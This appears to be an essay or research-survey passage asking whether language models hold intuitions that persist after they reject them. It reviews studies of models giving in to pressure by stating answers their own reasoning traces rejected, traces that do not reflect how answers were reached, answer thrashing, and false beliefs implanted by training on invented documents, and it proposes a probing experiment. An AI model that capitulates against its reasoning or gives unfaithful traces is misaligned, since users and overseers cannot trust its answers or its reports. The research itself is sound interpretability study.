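Most of these experiments are about facts, whereas the standard examples of persisting intellectual seemings come from logic and set theory. People often hesitate to call the argument "All fish live in trees; salmon are fish; so salmon live in trees" valid, even though its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were. They also mistakenly accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" as valid, when only its premises and conclusion are true and the conclusion doesn't follow.

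Language models also confuse an argument's validity with its plausibility, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) gives an internal explanation. Both properties have directions in the models' activations, and the two directions are closely aligned. Pushing activations along either direction changed the models' judgements about the other property. Models with more closely aligned directions were more biased by an argument's content. Using directions built to separate the two properties reduced this bias and improved the models' reasoning.

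Because of this alignment, a researcher who trains a validity probe can't assume that its score measures validity alone. When the probe classifies the argument about salmon as invalid, its score may reflect the absurdity of the conclusion. If the model has correctly answered "valid", the researcher would find a dissociation in the same direction as Mira's, with a true answer and an internal signal for the false one. The signal would also have some influence on the model's behaviour, which not every signal that a probe can read does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a state that probes could read from Gemma's activations, but steering along it failed to control Gemma's behaviour.

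This case is closer to an illusion than the Canberra case, but it faces Williamson's objection about the colour patches, that what still seems true must be the very thing the subject has rejected. A model that calls the argument valid has not rejected the claim that salmon don't live in trees, and has no reason to. If the signal represents only that claim, it is an ordinary true representation that interferes with answering a question about logic. It would be a persisting seeming only if it represented the argument itself as invalid, and still did so after the model had worked through the argument and found it valid.

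## Has the model rejected anything? Reasoning that reaches one answer and states another

Mira's seeming counts as persisting after rejection only because she has judged that the lines are equal. A model that answers "Sydney" in a single step may not have judged anything to be false. Reasoning models are better test cases because they write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If a trace includes Sydney as a possible answer, then a reason against it, and ends with Canberra, the model has done something that at least resembles rejecting Sydney.

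### Correct reasoning, wrong answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested whether reasoning models keep their correct answers under repeated pressure. They asked a question, recorded the answer, and then challenged it eight times in the same conversation, repeating the question each time. The challenges contained no evidence. They included "Are you sure?", insults, appeals to majority opinion, a claim of expertise and two suggestions of specific wrong answers. Their order varied between questions.

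The researchers took 700 questions from each of three sets: general knowledge with four options (MT-Consistency), 14 academic subjects with mostly ten options (MMLU-Pro), and school mathematics with numerical answers (GSM8K). After every round, they recorded whether the stated answer and the trace's conclusion were each correct. They used a language model to identify the trace's conclusion, without giving it the question or the correct answer.

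| | Stated answer correct | Stated answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace concludes the correct answer** | The model holds firm | *Unfaithful capitulation* |
| **Trace concludes a wrong answer** | The model is right despite its reasoning | Reasoning and answer are both wrong |

One question is about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the correct option is C. After a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B works through the question again in its reasoning trace and reaches C, but then gives D in its reply.

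To compare models, Li and colleagues looked at the first round in which a correct answer turned wrong and calculated how often the trace was still correct at that point:

| | MT-Consistency | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 50.7% of 67 flips | 50.0% of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 12.8% of 179 | 14.6% of 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.7% of 14 | 52.9% of 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.0% of 21 | 22.2% of 9 |

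Gemma wrote its reasoning as part of the reply, whereas GPT-OSS and Qwen with reasoning on wrote theirs in a separate segment. Qwen's rate was 55.1 per cent on MT-Consistency questions with the options removed, and 32.0 per cent on GSM8K, where the answer is the last number in the calculation.

In Li and colleagues' results, reasoning mostly stopped Qwen from giving in, and the flips that remained were more often ones with a correct trace. On MT-Consistency, Qwen's answer flipped on 12.0 per cent of questions with reasoning on and 30.1 per cent with it off. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table shows that the first flip was an unfaithful capitulation on 6.1 per cent of questions with reasoning and 3.9 per cent without. All other flips fell from 26.2 per cent without reasoning to 5.9 per cent with it. These results support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that a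 separate reasoning segment creates the gap between trace and answer.

### The hand-off from reasoning to answer

To find where the wrong answer came from, Li and colleagues measured the probability of each option's letter just after the trace ended, where the answer letter comes next. In 84 per cent of the cases of unfaithful capitulation, the correct letter was the most probable, and its average probability was 0.82. The reasoning had reached the right answer but the full reply contained another, so they place the failure in the step from reasoning to answer. They suspect that late attention to a wrong letter the user has suggested overrides the correct one, but they didn't intervene on attention to test this.

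The paper describes this as a test on 12,600 answers, but the 84 per cent comes from 80 cases. Different lead-ins to the letter, including the model's own wording, gave similar results (84 to 91 per cent). Chance may account for some of the cases. If the system samples its tokens, a correct letter with a probability of 0.82 will not be chosen 18 per cent of the time, even if nothing overrides it. Li and colleagues selected cases in which the answer was wrong, so their sample would include these chance errors.

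In the opposite class, where the trace was wrong and the stated answer right, the correct letter was the most probable in only 1.5 per cent of 197 cases. The letter probabilities evidently follow the trace's conclusion, whether or not it is correct. They show that the conclusion carries over to the start of the reply, but they aren't independent evidence that the model knows the answer.

Unfaithful capitulation is closer to a rejection than one-step sycophancy is, because a trace that concludes C has ruled out D. But nobody measured whether the model represented D as true when it wrote D. The model may have been like the students in Asch's experiment who named the wrong line to go along with the majority. Some of the traces were also less decided than the term "unfaithful capitulation" implies. When GPT-4o read 100 of them as a second judge, it found the same conclusion as the first judge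 in 86 and no clear conclusion in 13. It found a clear conclusion in every trace it checked from cases where the model held firm.

### Is the written reasoning a judgement?

A trace may not report the process that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the trace, and used a second language model to check whether the text up to that point had reached an answer. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the second model could identify it from the text. The trace continued as if the answer were still undecided. On graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates, especially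 for DeepSeek-R1.

The mismatch can also go the other way. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted an error into a model's reasoning. In 41 to 59 per cent of cases on one set of harder mathematics problems, the visible reasoning never corrected the error, but the final answer was right.

Because of this objection, we can't treat every written "so it isn't Sydney" as a rejection, particularly on a recall question such as Australia's capital. But written conclusions can still sometimes be judgements. Mira can judge the lines equal and be mistaken about what convinced her, as long as her conclusion guides what she does next. We can apply the same test to a conclusion in a trace. In unfaithful capitulation, the conclusion fails immediately because the model's answer contradicts it. Li and colleagues report that the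 reasoning in these conversations stays correct through later challenges, but this may not reflect a stable verdict, since they repeated the question each time and the model may have worked the answer out afresh.

Boppana and colleagues also found that when a model backtracks in its trace, the response nearly always contains a large shift in the probe's reading. Their results were inconsistent on whether the two happen at the same moment. Written changes of mind therefore seem to reflect internal ones, but a researcher can't assume that the sentence announcing a change marks when it happened.

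### Answer thrashing

The closest known case to the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer but kept writing another, which Anthropic calls *answer thrashing*. In the published example, the model is finding the area S of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It notices the mistake and writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." It then switches between the two answers many times, blames a demon, and at one point decides to accept 48 and move on. Finally, it derives 24 again but gives 48 as its answer.

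The cause was probably an error in the training data. The correct area is 24, but the data listed 48 as the answer, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic's researchers traced the output back through the network to a feature, an internal signal with a recognisable role, that promotes saying "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the problem, before any reasoning. The researchers also used a tool that describes activations in words. When they applied it to a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

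Several of the five conditions for a persisting seeming are clearly met. The model judges, with good reason, that the answer is not 48. The tendency towards 48 survives that judgement, returns each time, and is strong enough to determine the final answer. As in Mira's case, the persisting answer is false and the reasoned one is true, whereas in sycophancy any surviving signal favours the truth. Being drawn to 48 while judging it wrong is not in itself irrational. Giving 48 as the final answer is a failing, but it would also be a failing if Mira cut her string to match how the lines look.

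The doubtful condition is that the state represents its content as true. In January, people often write the previous year by habit, even though they know what year it is and the old date doesn't seem true to them as they write it. A feature that promotes saying "48" could be a similar habit. The description of 48 as the standard answer is better evidence of a state about the problem itself, but it comes from one token in one transcript.

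Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview makes the habit explanation more likely. That model also thrashed over variable names in code, which are neither true nor false, and Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. It estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, and the model recovers in most of them.

In interviews before release, Claude Opus 4.6 described thrashing as being "pulled by a force you can't control". This is weak evidence, since Anthropic had shown drafts of the card to some of the instances it interviewed. Taken at face value, the remark describes a compulsion to write something rather than an answer that still looks right. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the model represents "the area is 48" as true when it isn't about to write the number.

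### What happens to an answer after a model gives it up

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back a wrong answer without prompting. Asked for a politician born in New York City, for example, a model might say "Hillary Clinton". They kept only wrong answers that conflicted with the model's own replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights took back at most about a quarter of these answers.

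Yang and Jia trained a truth probe on one set of questions and applied it to models' answers to others. The probe was better at predicting which answers a model would retract than which were correct. The models tended to retract an answer when the probe scored it as false. When Yang and Jia pushed activations at the end of the answer towards "false", the models retracted it more than 70 per cent of the time, and pushing towards "true" almost eliminated retraction.

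On this evidence, the models tend to reject claims that have a low truth score, whereas Mira rejects a claim that still seems true to her. But the models were only continuing a text and had no equivalent of her ruler, so the truth signal may have been the main thing that could lead them to retract an answer. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which can derive a contrary answer step by step, and took their main probe reading before any retraction.

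Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, could follow an answer after a model abandoned it. Their model applies the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, and after each pass they could read off the answer it would give. When the model is asked what starfish are if they aren't fish, its leading answer is first "fish" and then "echinoderm". It switched like this on 32 per cent of 260 questions, and in 72 per cent of those cases the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

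This looks like a tempting answer giving way to a considered one, but the readings can't show whether the tempting answer still seems true, because they are probabilities of competing answers. When "echinoderm" rises towards 100 per cent, "fish" has to fall. Similarly, if Mira had to divide 100 points between "equal" and "unequal", giving more to one would leave fewer for the other. Testing for persistence requires a separate truth score for the rejected claim.

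Information can also keep competing after a later statement has replaced it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which a user changes a preference, say from gluten-free to Mediterranean food, and then asked for the current one. When two models wrongly gave an old preference, a probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85 and 82 per cent. More relevantly, in five models, conflicting updates shifted attention towards the old preferences even when the answer was correct. This resembles the delay in people who give the scientific answer while an older theory competes with it. But the old preference is still in the text, and paying attention to a word isn't the same as representing a claim as true. The study probed only for the current preference and didn't test whether the old one still scored as true.

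A changed answer also doesn't guarantee that the model has judged the old one false. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. They then withdrew the winner's priority. When the winner also had the highest score, the choice should have stayed the same, but the average accuracy of ten models fell from 100 to 46.7 per cent. Many of them dropped a conclusion that was still justified. This is the opposite of an intuition that persists after rejection, and it seems more like an automatic reaction to the withdrawal than a judgement that the old answer was wrong.

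Genuine corrections are also hard to find. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 84 to 89 per cent of traces from three reasoning models contained only one distinct answer, which the model typically proposed several times. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tried to test whether repairing its own code leaves a detectable difference in a model's activations, but had too few successful repairs to analyse. Researchers who want to study whether a rejected answer persists will probably have to create the tempting answer themselves.

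### Falsehoods implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created false beliefs in models by training them on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as established. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested 24 such claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B.

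The models used the more plausible claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them in debates with another model. They mostly kept these claims even when the researchers said that their training had included something false and told them to rely on common sense. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to the 1,200 tokens tested, made almost no difference. In one trace, Qwen acknowledges that 350°F is common advice but decides on 450°F. When a model defends a false claim after scrutiny, it hasn't rejected the claim, so the claim is a false belief rather than a seeming that persists after rejection.

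Claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, instead of the correct inverse-square law, applied the false law to physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the false law, the model identified it as an error. The model accepted and rejected the same claim in different conversations, so it may hold two contradictory beliefs that it never brings together, which is one of the special circumstances Koksvik set aside.

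A persuasive prompt, by contrast, made a standard truth probe score the false claim as true and the real fact as false, but the models often abandoned the claim in debate. Slocum and colleagues infer that the models had never really believed it. The researchers used the probe on separate multiple-choice questions, not after the debates, so the results don't show whether the claim still scored as true once a model had abandoned it. If it did, this would be a good candidate for a persisting seeming.

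They also found that, in a smaller model, a stricter probe trained on both implanted and ordinary facts could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, though not the most plausible ones. The probe may have detected a difference in wording rather than disbelief by the model, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### A proposed experiment

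None of these studies measured the truth score of a tempting answer both before and after a model rejected it through reasoning. The experiment proposed below would do so.

Take a variant of the bat-and-ball problem. A notebook and a pen cost $2.30 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, so how much is the pen? The tempting answer is 30 cents and the correct one is 15. The researcher would:

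1. ask for an immediate answer, and keep the questions on which the model gives the tempting one;
2. read the truth score of "The pen costs 30 cents" and, separately, of "The pen costs 15 cents";
3. let the model reason in writing until it concludes that 30 cents is wrong;
4. ask for the price of ten pens, to check that the model now relies on 15 cents;
5. read both truth scores again.

Requesting an immediate answer compensates for the shortage of natural corrections. Longer reasoning alone may not remove the model's tendency toward its initial answer, since *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that no model's cognitive biases reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. The fourth step therefore excludes cases in which the only evidence of a change is the model's statement that it changed its mind. The researcher should also give the model equally long but faulty arguments against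 correct answers. If it abandons correct answers just as readily, its corrections don't depend on whether the argument is sound.

The main difficulty is that the text now contains the rejected answer. A probe might respond to the words "30 cents", or to the sentence that rejects them, rather than to a lasting state of the model. Earlier work shows that this problem can be serious. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 56 per cent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion in the text that the probe read. In another, a language model that saw only the text predicted success about as well as the probe. A partial remedy is to include another wrong answer, such as 40 cents, and have the reasoning mention and reject it equally often. But 30 cents might still look more plausible from the text alone, because $2.30 minus $2 is 30 cents.

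Training offers a stronger control. The researcher makes two copies of a model and trains one on documents that assert the inverse-cube law and the other on similar documents about something else. The first copy then works through evidence about planetary orbits and rejects the law, and both copies process exactly the same text. Any remaining difference between their scores can't come from the words alone. With invented numbers, where a positive score means "true":

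| Truth score | Copy trained on the false law | Other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-cube law, before the correction | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| Inverse-cube law, after the correction | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Unrelated falsehood, after the correction | −2.2 | −2.3 |

The gap between the copies on the law shrinks from 4.0 to 3.0, so three-quarters of it remains after the rejection. The last row shows that training hasn't raised the first copy's scores for every falsehood. The law also still scores above zero, as one would expect if it still seemed true. If its score after the correction were −1.4, a gap of 1.0 would remain, but the first copy would represent the law as false, only less firmly than the other copy does.

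The copies still differ in that the first wrote the correction and the other only read it. The researcher can repeat the test with a correction written by the other copy. The probe's training data should include conversations in which a speaker says false things, because Lampinen and colleagues showed that a probe's output can reverse when the model plays a role.

Even if the score survives, the state may not pull the model towards the false law. To test whether it does, the researcher could ask for quick answers to new physics problems, with and without ablating the truth direction while the model processes the law. If ablation makes inverse-cube answers less common and leaves accuracy on unrelated problems unchanged, the state was pulling the model towards a law it had rejected. If the score survives but ablation changes nothing, the state could be a seeming only on a view like Chudnoff's.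 If the score falls to the other copy's level as soon as the model rejects the law, the case is like the shape outside the window, which stops looking like a bird once one sees that it is a balloon.
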